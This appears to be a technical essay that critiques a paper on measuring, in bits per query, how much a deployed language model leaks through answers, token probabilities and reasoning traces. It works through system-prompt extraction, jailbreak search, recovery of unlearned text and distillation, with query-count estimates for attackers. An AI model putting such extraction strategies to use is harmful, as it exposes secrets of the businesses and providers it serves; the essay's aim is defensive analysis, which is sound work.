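# How much a deployed language model can safely disclose: information-theoretic limits on answers, token probabilities and reasoning traces

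## What does a deployed language model disclose, and who can use it?

A large language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one and adds it to the text. Most people who use such a model don't have a copy of it. They send text to the servers of a company, called the provider, through a chat window or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. The provider sends back an answer and chooses whether to include the token probabilities or the reasoning that led to the answer.

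Each extra item a model discloses has legitimate uses. A developer who sees the probabilities can tell a confident answer from a guess, and one who sees the reasoning can find the step where it went wrong. The same items also help someone trying to obtain what the provider or its customers want to withhold. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, proposed measuring that help in bits, the unit of information, so that a provider could treat disclosure as a budget.

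### One query, followed through

Suppose a travel company builds a booking assistant on a provider's model. The company writes a system prompt, a hidden block of instructions that the service places before every customer's message. One line determines whether the assistant may grant refunds after thirty days. A customer asks for a refund on day forty.

The service joins the hidden instructions to the question and feeds both to the model. Many current models first write a reasoning trace, in which they restate the problem, try approaches and check results, and only then write the answer. For every token of either text the model computes a raw score, the logit, for each entry in its vocabulary, and turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. If s_i is the score of token i and p_i its probability, then

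log p_i = s_i − log Σ_j exp(s_j)

so a log-probability is just the logit minus a constant, the same constant for every candidate at that position. The service then draws a token at random according to the probabilities, often after a setting such as the decoding temperature has sharpened or flattened them.

The customer's software then receives either an answer or a refusal. A refusal is informative too, since the customer learns from it that the request touched a rule. In OpenAI's API reference *Create chat completion*, as it stood on 4 October 2026, refusals have a separate field from ordinary content. Anthropic also attaches a category to some refusals, from which the customer can learn which kind of rule the request touched.

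The provider may return token probabilities with the answer, giving the log-probability of each token and of its most likely alternatives. It can return the reasoning in full, as a summary, or as an encrypted copy that the customer's software can store and send back but cannot read. The encrypted copy lets the model use its earlier reasoning in the next turn of a conversation without the provider showing that reasoning to anyone.

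Services also disclose how many tokens the hidden reasoning used, because customers pay for them, and users can measure how long each reply takes to arrive. When a service streams an answer, an eavesdropper on the network can learn something about the text from the size of each piece, even if the connection is encrypted. To protect against this side-channel attack, OpenAI by default adds random characters that even out the sizes of the pieces. Customers who trust their network can switch this padding off.

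The signal, Z, is everything the service returns for one query. A disclosure regime is a fixed choice of what goes into Z, and Kaneko and Baldwin compare four: the answer alone, the answer with logits, the answer with the reasoning trace, and all three together. Their Z omits indirect signals such as response times and caching. Their university, MBZUAI, acknowledges this in *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), which lists both among the things that can leak more than the tokens do. "One query" also needs a careful definition, because OpenAI's interface lets a caller request up to 128 answers to the same input in a single call. A provider that counts calls can therefore badly undercount the answers it returns.

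### What providers return in late 2026

The three largest closed services have nearly the same policy on disclosing reasoning. The table below takes its information on reasoning from Anthropic's *Thinking* (as of 25 November 2026), OpenAI's guide to reasoning models (as of 22 November) and Google's guide to thinking (as of 6 September). Its information on token probabilities comes mainly from a survey of APIs in *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026).

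| Service | Full reasoning trace | Summary of reasoning | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | No | Yes; off by default on recent models | None |
| OpenAI (hosted GPT models) | No | Yes, on request; the newest models may require a verified organisation | Up to 20 candidates per position on some models, none on others |
| Google (Gemini) | No | Yes, on request | Up to 20 candidates per position |
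| Open-weight models, run by the user | Yes | Whatever the user adds | All of them |

Anthropic's policy is the most explicit. No setting of its API returns the raw trace. Customers can request either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, which is the default on Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.2, among others. Anthropic also warns that on several recent models, a request to spell out internal reasoning in the answer may be refused under the category "reasoning_extraction". The company's earlier practice was less strict. According to the October 2025 version of Anthropic's *extended thinking*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 still returned its full reasoning, and customers who needed the same from Claude 4 models could ask the sales team.

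OpenAI also withholds raw reasoning tokens, but it reports their exact number. It provides encrypted reasoning items and discards an item if a customer moves it to another organisation, another model family or a less capable model. OpenAI describes this as a safeguard against distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output. Google sends an encrypted "signature" with the reasoning. In its newer interface, described in Google's *Gemini thinking*, every reasoning step has a signature, while the readable summary is optional.

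Access to token probabilities varies by model and provider. An April 2026 survey by Liu and colleagues lists none for GPT-5 or Claude, the top five candidates for OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and the top twenty for GPT-4 and Gemini. However, the survey names model families more often than specific versions, and access can vary within a family. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one developer reported that a request for twenty candidates worked on GPT-5.4 but failed on GPT-5.4-mini. This is only one person's test, but it is consistent with OpenAI's warning that parameter support can differ between models. Saying that "GPT-5 returns no probabilities" is therefore too broad, and anyone who needs to know should test the exact model.

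DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, became known partly for showing users its model's reasoning. Kaneko told MBZUAI in November 2025 that this display led him to wonder whether visible reasoning makes attacks easier. His remark is evidence only of DeepSeek's earlier practice, since a hosted service can change what it displays at any time.

When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that define it), anyone with enough hardware can run the model and read every logit and every word of its reasoning. OpenAI publishes the weights of its gpt-oss models. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks companies that host these models to return the raw reasoning trace unless the caller excludes it, and adds that the company's own hosted models do not offer this. Whether reasoning is hidden therefore depends on the service, and one company can follow both policies at once.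 A company that hosts an open-weights model may still have secrets to protect, such as the system prompt it wrote.

### What an attacker is after

Most of the travel company's customers want refunds, but an attacker may want the rulebook. The target property, T, is whatever the attacker hopes to learn. Possible targets differ considerably in size and in who is harmed if they leak.

The hidden system prompt belongs to the business that wrote it. An attacker may want its full text, word for word, or just one fact about it, such as the refund rule. The second target is content that the provider has trained the model to withhold, such as instructions for causing harm. Kaneko and Baldwin reduce this to a yes/no flag for whether the attempt draws out a harmful reply. The flag simplifies the mathematics, but it holds much less information than the text the attacker wants.

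Attackers may also target training text, since a model can reproduce passages from its training data, some of them private or under copyright. Developers sometimes apply unlearning, further training that should make the model unable to reproduce a given text. To test whether an attacker can undo this, Kaneko and Baldwin make a model unlearn the body of a Wikibooks page and then try to recover it from the page's title. Liu and colleagues define the protected unit as any run of consecutive tokens of a chosen length, long for a copyrighted passage and short for something like a personal identifier. They also point out that the text need not be secret. A service that prints chapters of a famous novel may infringe copyright even though the novel is widely available and the reader learns nothing new. Counting the bits a reader learns would put this leak at zero, so it doesn't measure this harm.

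Last, an attacker may want the model itself, either its parameters or its skill. A rival can copy the skill without breaking in, by collecting enough of the model's answers, or better still its reasoning, and training its own model on them. OpenAI's rules for encrypted reasoning items are aimed at this kind of copying.

Auditors, who may work for the provider, a regulator or a customer, use the same signals to check what a model does or what it leaks. Liu and colleagues assume an auditor who sees the top few token probabilities, controls the decoding settings, and uses both to estimate how easily the model could output protected text. Kaneko and Baldwin want auditors to be able to say how close a given attack comes to the best possible attack. An auditor with an ordinary account sees the same signals as an attacker with one, so a provider that removes a signal from the public service also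 removes it for that auditor. The provider can avoid this by disclosing different signals to different people. OpenAI does this to a limited extent by requiring an identity check for summaries, and a provider can give its own staff access to everything.

### Counting what a reply gives away

The size of a secret depends on how uncertain the attacker is before asking. Information theory measures this uncertainty by entropy:

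H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

where the sum runs over the possible values t of the target and p(t) is the probability that the attacker gives to each. If the customer has no idea whether late refunds are allowed, both answers have probability one half and the entropy is exactly 1 bit. If the customer is already 90% sure that the rule forbids them, it is only 0.47 bits. A secret is worth less to somebody who has half guessed it.

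Mutual information is the average amount by which the signal shrinks this uncertainty:

I(Z;T) = H(T) − H(T|Z)

where H(T|Z) is the average entropy that remains once the attacker has seen the reply. Suppose the assistant never states the refund rule, but its tone leans one way or the other, and the lean agrees with the true rule 60% of the time, whichever rule it is. The customer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. After the reply the odds are 60 to 40, which has an entropy of 0.971 bits. The reply has leaked 0.029 bits.

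The same figure also comes from averaging the gains and losses from individual replies. When the lean agrees with the rule, the customer's belief in the truth rises from 0.5 to 0.6, a gain of log₂(0.6/0.5) = 0.263 bits. When it disagrees, that belief falls to 0.4, a loss of 0.322 bits. Weighted by 60% and 40%, these average to a gain of 0.029 bits. A single reply can therefore mislead the customer, although the average over many replies can never be negative. The leak also grows faster than the accuracy. A reply that agrees 70% of the time is twice as far above chance but leaks 0.119 bits, about four times as much. At 90%, the leak is 0.531 bits.

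A service that also returns token probabilities can disclose much more. Suppose the assistant's first word is "yes" with probability 0.6 if the rule allows late refunds and 0.4 if it does not. A customer who sees only the word gets 0.029 bits from one random draw. A customer who sees the probability, and knows what each value means, gets the entire bit from a single query. Real attackers rarely know this in advance, so real leaks are less clear-cut, but the example shows how a token probability can disclose more than the answer it accompanies.

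The information a reply leaks about a secret, I(Z;T), can never exceed H(T), because the remaining uncertainty cannot drop below zero. Even a ten-thousand-word reply about a yes/no secret leaks at most 1 bit. A longer secret can leak more. Sixteen random lowercase letters hold 16 × log₂ 26, or about 75 bits, and a reply that repeats them leaks all 75. Kaneko and Baldwin treat system prompts and unlearned pages this way, as one string out of an enormous number of possible strings. Ordinary English holds fewer bits than random letters would, because a reader can guess much of it, and a stock opening line of a system prompt holds almost none.

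The leakage I(Z;T) also cannot exceed the entropy of the signal, so a service that returned only "yes" or "no" would leak at most 1 bit per query about any secret, and an attacker would need at least 76 replies to be certain of the sixteen letters. Adding a signal can only raise the leakage or leave it unchanged. A reasoning trace about time zones adds nothing to what the customer knows about refunds, while one that quotes the refund rule reveals it completely. A leakage figure therefore applies to a particular signal and target, not to a disclosure regime as a whole.

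Shannon's measure also takes no account of computing power. If a reasoning trace is encrypted with a key much shorter than the trace, the ciphertext still carries information about the trace by this measure, although nobody without the key can read it in practice. For a real service, the measure should therefore be applied to what an attacker with realistic computing power could use.

Kaneko and Baldwin show that an attacker who wants to reduce the probability of being wrong about a target T to ε must send at least N = log(1/ε)/I(Z;T) queries, where I(Z;T) is the number of bits that each query leaks about T through the returned signal Z. The provider has to decide which signals to return, to whom, and for how many queries, so that ε doesn't fall below what the target's owner can accept.

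## How do leaked bits translate into a number of queries?

The formula log(1/ε)/I(Z;T) does not give a general minimum for the number of queries an attacker needs, so a provider cannot measure a leak in bits and use the formula to set a query limit that stops every attacker. An attacker who wants a yes/no fact can succeed with far fewer queries. An attacker who wants a long text needs far more, and a sound minimum exists for that case, but it depends much more on the length of the text than on ε. The formula is still useful for weak signals, where halving the leakage means an attacker needs about twice as many queries.

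### The channel model and the proof

Kaneko and Baldwin treat the service as a noisy channel that carries information from the secret to the attacker. The target T stays fixed throughout the attack. In round n the attacker sends a query X_n, which may depend on every earlier reply, and receives

Z_n = g(X_n, T, U_n)

where U_n is the model's own randomness, fresh each time. The leak per query is the most that any single query x can yield:

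I_max = max over x of I(Z;T | X = x)

Their first theorem states that any attacker who wants an error of at most ε needs N ≥ log₂(1/ε)/I_max queries, no matter how the attacker adapts the queries to the replies.

The proof starts from Fano's inequality, a standard result that links an attacker's remaining uncertainty to the chance of a wrong guess. Somebody who usually guesses right can't be very uncertain. If P is the probability of a wrong guess and K is the number of possible secrets, then

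H(T | all replies) ≤ h(P) + P·log₂(K−1)

where h(P) is the entropy of a yes/no event with probability P. The attacker has to collect enough information to bring H(T) down to this level. The proof next adds up what the N replies contribute, one after another, and caps the total at N·I_max. From these two facts it concludes that N·I_max ≥ log₂(1/ε).

A second theorem is meant to show that the minimum is exact. Under this theorem, if a yes/no secret has even odds, an attacker who stops as soon as the replies are convincing enough makes an average of at most log₂(1/ε)/I(Z;T) queries, plus a constant.

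The conference page for Kaneko and Baldwin's paper shows no erratum, and a search found no published corrections or reviews, though OpenReview, where NeurIPS conducts its reviewing, may have referees' reports. The October 2025 preprint contains the same two theorems under a different assumption. It assumes that signal and target are drawn afresh for each query, so the attacker would face a new secret each time and could not accumulate information about any one of them. The final version drops that assumption but leaves the proofs unchanged. *SPORE* (Cui, Yue and colleagues, 2026) already uses the formula to compare its own privacy attack with older ones, taking 1.5 bits per query as a reference for high leakage. Readers can check the arithmetic behind the objections that follow.

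### A yes/no secret breaks the formula

Suppose the travel company's assistant always answers truthfully when asked whether the refund rule allows late refunds. One query is enough to learn the rule, but the formula gives a higher number. The leak is 1 bit, so for an error of one in a thousand the formula gives log₂(1000)/1 = 9.97, or ten queries.

Setting ε to one half gives an even simpler check. Anyone can reach that error without any queries by tossing a coin. But for the assistant whose tone agrees with the rule 60% of the time, which leaks 0.029 bits per reply, the formula gives a minimum of about 34 queries.

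The fault lies in the last step of the proof. For a yes/no secret K is 2, so the second term in Fano's inequality vanishes and the attacker must collect

I(all replies; T) ≥ 1 − h(ε)

At ε = 0.001 this comes to 0.989 bits. The requirement never exceeds 1 bit, however small ε becomes, because the secret holds no more than that. Kaneko and Baldwin correctly note in their proof that h(ε) is less than log₂(1/ε) for small ε, but they then replace the whole requirement with log₂(1/ε). Fano's inequality subtracts h(ε), so replacing h(ε) with something larger gives N·I_max ≥ 1 − log₂(1/ε). At ε = 0.001 the right-hand side is about −9, and any attack satisfies the inequality, even one with no queries, so it doesn't give a useful minimum.

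The gap can be calculated exactly for the 60% assistant. An attacker can ask the same question a fixed number of times and accept the majority answer. Under the binomial distribution, the probability that the majority is wrong first drops below one in a thousand at 235 replies (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties), whereas the formula gives 343.

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test needs fewer replies on average because it lets the attacker stop early. Each reply multiplies the odds of the side it favours by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the odds depend only on one side's lead, meaning how many more replies favour it than the other. If the attacker stops once either side leads by 18, the odds in its favour are 1.5¹⁸, or 1,478 to 1, and the error is 0.07%. The true side gains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per reply on average, so a lead of 18 takes about 90 replies. A lead of 17 takes about 85, but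 its error of 0.101% is slightly above the target.

The table repeats the calculation for more reliable replies, all at ε = 0.001. Values that come from a formula are not rounded up to whole queries.

| | Replies right 60% of the time | Right 90% of the time | Always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak per query, I | 0.029 bits | 0.531 bits | 1 bit |
| Claimed minimum, log₂(1/ε)/I | 343 | 18.8 | 9.97 |
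| Majority vote, number fixed in advance | 235 | 9 | 1 |
| Wald's test, average number | 90 | 5 | 1 |
| Minimum that Fano's inequality supports, (1 − h(ε))/I | 34 | 1.9 | 0.99 |

Which of the two attacks matters depends on how the provider intervenes. If it cuts everyone off after a fixed number of queries, no way of reading these replies beats the majority vote, so 235 is the relevant figure. If it only charges for queries, the relevant figure for an attacker with many such secrets to learn is Wald's average, because a few long runs add little to the total bill. Both numbers are well under the claimed minimum.

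The figures in the table are calculated assuming that every reply is a fresh, independent draw and that the attacker knows which way each rule tilts the tone. If a real service returns an identical reply to a repeated question, because it caches replies or decodes at temperature zero, the second reply gives the attacker no new information. The attacker then has to vary the question, and if the misleading replies share a common cause, asking more questions helps less than the table suggests. This offers some protection, but it can't rescue the theorem, because the theorem's own model includes fresh randomness in every reply.

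### Evidence and uncertainty

The number 85 has a simple origin. In the 60% example, each reply is worth log₂(1.5) = 0.585 bits of evidence for the side it leans towards. If late refunds really are allowed, 60% of replies add that amount to the case for "yes" and 40% take it away, so the evidence for the truth grows by 0.117 bits per reply on average. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the replies under the two rules:

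D(p₁‖p₀) = Σ p₁(z)·log₂(p₁(z)/p₀(z))

where p₁(z) is the probability of reply z if the rule allows refunds and p₀(z) its probability if it doesn't. An error of one in a thousand means odds of 999 to 1, or 9.96 bits of evidence. Dividing 9.96 by 0.117 gives 85.

Mutual information instead measures how much of the customer's initial 1 bit of uncertainty has been removed. This differs most from the amount of evidence when the customer is nearly certain. Going from 99% sure to 99.9% sure takes another 3.3 bits of evidence but removes only 0.07 bits of uncertainty, because little was left. Evidence can keep accumulating without limit even though uncertainty cannot fall below zero. In Kaneko and Baldwin's formula, the numerator, log₂(1/ε), is almost exactly the evidence an attacker needs, while the denominator is the uncertainty that one query removes, so the formula mixes two different quantities.

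Older results on this kind of problem distinguish between them. *Active sequential hypothesis testing* (2012) studies an investigator who chooses each query based on earlier replies, as an adaptive attacker does. One of its lower bounds divides the required evidence by the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence that any available query offers. *Sequential multiple testing with multiple hypotheses and prior information* (2026) also has Kullback–Leibler divergences in the denominator of its lower bound. For the 60% assistant, a bound of this type implies that any strategy based on its replies needs at least about 85 queries on average at ε = 0.001, which is the lower limit that the mutual-information formula was supposed to provide.

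Kaneko and Baldwin do use the divergence in their second proof, but they equate the mutual information, I, with the average of the two divergences, D(p₁‖p₀) and D(p₀‖p₁). In the 60% example, that average is 0.117 and I is 0.029. With even odds, the average exceeds I whenever the two reply distributions differ, because I is the average divergence of each distribution from their equal mixture, which is closer to both than they are to each other. A convexity argument shows that the average divergence between the two is at least twice I. Comparing the power series of the two quantities term by term raises the factor to at least four, and the ratio is very close to four when the signal is weak.

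This mistake is less damaging than the one in the first theorem. The true divergence is larger than the proof assumes, so Wald's test needs fewer queries than the second theorem's upper bound, and the bound still holds. However, the claim that this bound matches a minimum number of queries fails.

An attacker who has to choose the number of queries in advance can't stop early, and another quantity governs that case. The error of the best test falls roughly as 2 to the power of minus N times the Chernoff information, which is

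−log₂ of the smallest value, over λ between 0 and 1, of Σ p₀(z)^λ · p₁(z)^(1−λ)

*Sequentiality and Adaptivity Gains in Active Hypothesis Testing* (2012) uses the same sum to define the Rényi divergence. For the 60% assistant, the sum is smallest at λ = ½, where it equals 2·√(0.6·0.4) = 0.980, so the Chernoff information is 0.0294 bits. The mutual information is 0.0290 bits. The two quantities are nearly equal for any weak signal, which probably explains why the formula looks plausible.

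After N independent replies about a yes/no secret with even odds, the best test has an error of at most ½ · 2^(−NC), where C is the Chernoff information, which is never smaller than I. An attacker who sends log₂(1/ε)/I such queries and uses the best test will therefore always get the error below ε, so for these secrets the published "minimum" is always enough. In practice fewer queries will do, and the margin narrows only slowly as ε shrinks. At an error of one in a trillion, the majority vote still needs about 1,210 replies, while the formula gives 1,372.

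A defender can still use the formula to work out how much harder an attack becomes when a weak leak is halved, though not whether 300 queries are safe. When the signal is weak, mutual information, Chernoff information and Kullback–Leibler divergence all shrink in proportion to the square of the lean. Suppose the assistant's tone agrees with the rule only 51% of the time, which makes the lean a tenth of what it was. The formula then gives about 34,500 queries, the majority vote about 23,900 and Wald's test about 8,600. Each is roughly a hundred times its earlier value, so the ratios between them have barely changed. When the signal is strong, the formula gives the wrong proportions too, because mutual information levels off at 1 bit while the evidence in one reply can grow without limit.

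### Long secrets have a sound minimum

With a long secret, counting bits works much better. Let the secret have K equally likely values, so that its entropy is log₂K. Fano's inequality becomes easier to handle if h(P) is rounded up to 1 and K − 1 up to K. An attacker whose error is at most ε then has at most 1 + ε·log₂K bits of uncertainty left, and must have learned at least (1−ε)·log₂K − 1 bits. Let C be the most that any one query can reveal, whatever the attacker has already come to believe. N queries reveal at most N·C bits on average, so

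N ≥ ((1−ε)·log₂K − 1)/C

Take a secret of 200 bits, about as much as 43 random lowercase letters, with ε = 0.05 and C = 1.5 bits per query. The attacker has to learn 0.95 × 200 − 1 = 189 bits, which takes at least 126 queries. The formula log₂(1/ε)/I gives 2.9, or three queries. This is a valid lower bound but a weak one, because three replies of 1.5 bits each carry only 4.5 of the 200 bits.

Kaneko and Baldwin derive nearly this bound, but with I(Z;T) where C should be. They then replace the numerator with log₂(1/ε), which is smaller for large K. This substitution is valid, but it removes the secret's length from the bound, and that length was the secret's main protection. If the secret grows from 200 bits to 400, the sound bound rises from 126 queries to 253, while the simplified one stays at 2.9. In their summary, they nevertheless state that log(1/ε)/I gives the right order of magnitude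 for every kind of target.

A similar slip affects numerical secrets, such as a price ceiling that the assistant may not reveal. For an attacker who wants to place a number from a known range within a fixed margin δ, with a chance ε of missing, the paper derives a requirement of (1−ε)·log₂(range/δ) − log₂e bits. It says that log₂(1/ε) comes to dominate this expression as ε goes to zero, but the expression contains no such term and approaches a constant. For a number between 0 and 100 and a margin of 1, that constant is about 5.2 bits. A log₂(1/ε) term does appear if the margin shrinks in step with ε, as in the paper's appendix, because ε then also measures the precision of the answer, and finer precision requires more bits.

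An earlier paper, *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai, 2025), gives a simpler bound. It studies attackers who extract company documents from an assistant through a series of harmless-looking questions. It divides the secret's entropy by the leak per query, H(S)/ℓ, to get the number of queries needed for full recovery. For a 200-bit secret and a leak of 1.5 bits per query, the result is 134 queries. The bound with ε gives 126 because it allows a 5% chance of failure.

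One of their examples is a nine-digit project code, which holds about 30 bits, so revealing it takes at least 30 yes/no questions. Their case study reports recovering an n-bit secret, such as an access key, with over 99% success in roughly n yes/no questions. An attacker can thus come very close to the minimum when the model answers cleanly. The case study is a simulation they designed, so it doesn't show how often a deployed assistant would answer such questions.

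### Why the leak has to cover every belief

In the enterprise paper, Balashov and colleagues correctly define the leak at each step given all earlier replies. Kaneko and Baldwin's more elaborate theorem caps the leak from every query at I_max, the most that a query can reveal at the attacker's starting belief, before any reply has arrived. This cap can fail because a later query can reveal far more.

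Suppose the travel company's hidden prompt contains one of 4,096 equally likely voucher codes, 1,024 for each of four regions. The secret holds 12 bits. One possible question gets the assistant to name the region, which is worth 2 bits. Another gets it to print the code if the code belongs to, say, the northern region, and to reply that there is none otherwise. At the start, that question is a gamble. A quarter of the time it reveals everything, and in the remaining cases it only rules out one region. Its average yield is

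h(¼) + ¼ × 10 = 0.81 + 2.5 = 3.31 bits

where the 10 is the number of bits in a choice among 1,024 codes. If the attacker can only ask about the region or about one region's codes, no opening query does better than this, so I_max is 3.31. To learn 12 bits at 3.31 bits per query should take four queries. But an attacker who asks for the region first then knows which region's code to request, and the second query yields the full 10 bits. Two queries recover all 12.

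Replacing I_max with C corrects the calculation. C, the most a query can yield under any belief, is 10 bits, so for ε = 0.05 the bound is (0.95 × 12 − 1)/10 = 1.04, and at least two queries are needed. *Active sequential hypothesis testing* likewise defines mutual information for the investigator's current belief, and uses it in a bound intended for large numbers of hypotheses.

This makes C hard to determine. Measuring the average leak over a sample of queries, each put to the model as if it were the attacker's first, gives a value closer to I_max or below it. Without further evidence, the only upper limit on C comes from the number of different replies the service can give. For ordinary text that limit is very high. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 16.6 bits per token, so a 100-token reply could carry about 1,660 bits. The true value of C is usually much lower, since most of a reply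 has nothing to do with the secret, but a bound based on a lower value is only as reliable as the evidence for that value.

Even a correct C is only an average, and a single query can reveal far more. For example, an assistant might have a 0.75% chance of printing the entire 200-bit secret on each query and otherwise give a refusal that reveals nothing. The leak is 0.0075 × 200 = 1.5 bits per query, as in the earlier example. An attacker who wants 95% certainty needs 398 queries, well above the minimum of 126. But an attacker has a 53% chance of getting the whole secret within a hundred queries, and a 0.75% chance of getting it with just one. MBZUAI describes N·I, queries times bits per query, as a cap on the attacker's rate of progress. With C in place of I, it is a valid cap on the average number of bits learned, but an attacker can still get the secret early by luck, and a provider with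 a million users has to expect that some will.

### Learning a secret and finding a prompt that works

So far the attacker has wanted to learn something that is already fixed. In a jailbreak, the attacker instead wants the model to produce a harmful reply, and any prompt that achieves this is enough.

Kaneko and Baldwin's definitions conflate searching with learning a secret. They introduce ε as the probability that the attack has still not succeeded after N queries, which describes a search, but in their theorem ε is the probability that the attacker's guess about T is wrong, which describes learning a secret. The meaning of T also changes. In the channel model, T exists before the replies and shapes them, but for jailbreaks it is a success flag that the attacker computes from the reply.

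A plain search shows how much this matters. Suppose each attempt works with probability s, independently of the others. The chance of having failed N times in a row is (1−s)^N, so the attacker needs

N = log(1/ε)/log(1/(1−s))

attempts. Since the attacker can read success or failure straight off the answer text, a signal that includes the answer contains the flag in full, and the mutual information is simply the flag's entropy, h(s). The next table compares the two formulas at ε = 0.001.

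| Chance that one attempt works | Attempts needed | log₂(1/ε)/I with I = h(s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 688 | 123 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 |
| 90% | 3 | 21 |
| 99% | 2 | 123 |

The last column is the same for a model that almost always resists and for one that almost never does, because entropy measures how hard the outcome is to predict, and both models are equally predictable. The relevant quantity for a search is s, not the number of bits in the success flag.

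Information can still greatly speed up a search if the target is chosen properly. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 candidate prompts works. If every refusal looks the same, the attacker must try them one by one, which takes 512 attempts on average and 1,023 to bring the failure rate below one in a thousand. If each reply instead revealed which half of the remaining candidates contains the working prompt, ten replies would identify it and an eleventh query would use it. The target here is the identity of the working prompt, which holds 10 bits, and the bound for long secrets applies to it.

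That bound stops applying once many prompts work, because the attacker can use any of them. If 64 of the 1,024 candidates succeed, a random choice already has a 6% chance, and a hint that narrows the candidates to those that work needs to supply only about 4 bits instead of 10. Only experiments can settle how far real refusals and reasoning traces guide a search in this way.

### The claimed jump from 1/ε to log(1/ε)

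Kaneko and Baldwin give two inconsistent accounts of how the number of queries falls when a service goes from leaking nothing to leaking a little, but they derive neither, and neither follows from their theorems. The introduction says that an attacker needs roughly 1/ε queries when I is close to zero, and that a small fixed leak reduces this to log(1/ε). For ε = 0.001, that would be a fall from about a thousand queries to about ten, before dividing by the leak. The abstract describes a collapse "from quadratic to logarithmic", but 1/ε is not quadratic in any relevant quantity, and a quadratic law would give a million queries. MBZUAI repeats the 1/ε version and calls it a phase change.

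For a fixed secret there is no such jump. If the replies carry no information, no number of queries helps, and the error on an even-odds yes/no secret stays at one half. If they carry a little, the number of queries grows with log(1/ε) from the start. A weaker signal means more queries are needed, but their number depends on ε in the same way. With the 51% assistant, reducing the error from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand raises the formula's figure by a third, from 34,500 to about 46,000. With the 60% assistant, the figure also rises by a third, from 343 to 457.

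A law like 1/ε can also arise in a search because targets differ in difficulty, which has little to do with leakage. The plain search above is logarithmic in ε, even though a failed attempt teaches the attacker nothing, but that calculation assumed the same success rate for every target. Suppose instead that each target has its own chance of success per attempt, equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The share of targets still unbroken after N attempts is then 1/(N+1), so reducing it to one in a thousand takes 999 attempts. Nearly all of those attempts are needed only for the hardest targets. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) reports both patterns in experiments, with attack success improving slowly, as a power of the number of samples, without an injected adversarial prompt and exponentially with one.

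The word "quadratic" may come from the other quadratic relationship in this subject, in which the number of queries needed grows with the inverse square of the lean. A tone that agrees with the secret 51% of the time has a tenth of the lean of one that agrees 60% of the time, so learning the secret from it takes a hundred times as many queries.

MBZUAI suggests asking how transparent a service can be before it drops into "the logarithmic regime where attacks get cheap". For a fixed yes/no secret, any leak puts the service in that regime, so there is no threshold to stay below. Disclosing less still slows the attacker, because each halving of a weak bias in the answers roughly quadruples the number of queries needed.

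## Do experiments bear out the bits-per-query rule?

Attackers in Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments succeeded in far fewer queries when they could use token probabilities or reasoning traces. This supports the claim that extra signals help attackers, but it does not establish that the bits leaked per query determine how many queries an attack needs. A higher success rate per attempt would produce almost the same pattern, and the paper describes no control for it. The leakage figures are also lower-bound estimates, so a provider that relied on them could set its query limit too high.

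### How a critic network estimates leakage

The calculations about the travel company's assistant assumed known probabilities. Nobody knows these for a real model, and researchers can't estimate them by counting how often each reply occurs, because two long replies are almost never identical. Researchers instead train a neural network, called a critic, to distinguish true pairs, which join a reply to its own target value, from shuffled pairs, which join it to a value from another query. If replies carry no information about the target, no critic can tell the two kinds apart.

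The critic gives each pair a score f(z,t). Kaneko and Baldwin train it with three objectives, known as MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE:

MINE: mean of f over true pairs − log(mean of exp f over shuffled pairs)

NWJ: mean of f over true pairs − (1/e) × (mean of exp f over shuffled pairs)

InfoNCE: mean over the batch of log[exp f(z_i,t_i) / ((1/B) Σ_j exp f(z_i,t_j))]

Training maximises each expression, and the final value is the estimate in nats, which is divided by 0.693 to convert it to bits. The MINE and NWJ expressions both rise when the critic gives true pairs high scores and fall when it gives shuffled pairs high scores, but they use different penalties for the shuffled pairs. InfoNCE uses a multiple-choice test in which the critic must pick the right target value for each reply from a batch of B.

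With exact averages, none of the three bounds can exceed the true mutual information, however bad the critic f is. MINE and NWJ reach it when f is the logarithm of p(z,t)/(p(z)p(t)) plus a constant, which can take any value for MINE but must be 1 for NWJ. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) explains that MINE's bound is tighter than NWJ's for the same underlying ratio. *Tight Mutual Information Estimation With Contrastive Fenchel-Legendre Optimization* (2021) derives InfoNCE by extending NWJ to many samples.

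For the assistant whose tone agrees with the refund rule 60% of the time, the ideal critic scores a match at ln 1.2 = 0.182 and a mismatch at ln 0.8 = −0.223. MINE then gives 0.0201 natural units, or 0.029 bits, which is correct. If the critic is overconfident and doubles both scores, MINE drops to 0.0015 bits and NWJ, with its constant added, drops to 0.0004 bits. The assistant still leaks 0.029 bits, so a low estimate may only mean that the critic is poor.

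Kaneko and Baldwin build their critic on RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that processes text but does not generate it. They train a separate critic for each kind of attack, keeping RoBERTa's weights fixed and training only two added layers for 20,000 steps in batches of 32. They report the largest of the three estimates. RoBERTa accepts at most 512 tokens at a time. Reasoning traces are often much longer, and Kaneko and Baldwin do not explain what happened to the tokens beyond that limit.

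### Seven models and three targets

Kaneko and Baldwin tested five open-weight models (three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4) on all three targets. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o mini only on refused content. They label GPT-4o mini, a small model from July 2024, "GPT-4".

The experiments on hidden system prompts used 1,000 examples each for training, tuning and testing, and averaged results over five random draws. Those on refused content used AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Those on unlearned articles used Wikibooks pages with unique titles, because the attacker had only the title to work from.

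A recovered prompt or article counted as a success if it reached 0.80 on ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. In the usual balanced version of this score, an attacker who reproduces two thirds of a prompt exactly and adds nothing else gets 0.80, even if the missing third contains the refund rule. A jailbreak counted as a success if OpenAI's moderation classifier put the reply in any harmful category, which doesn't establish that the reply would help anyone cause harm.

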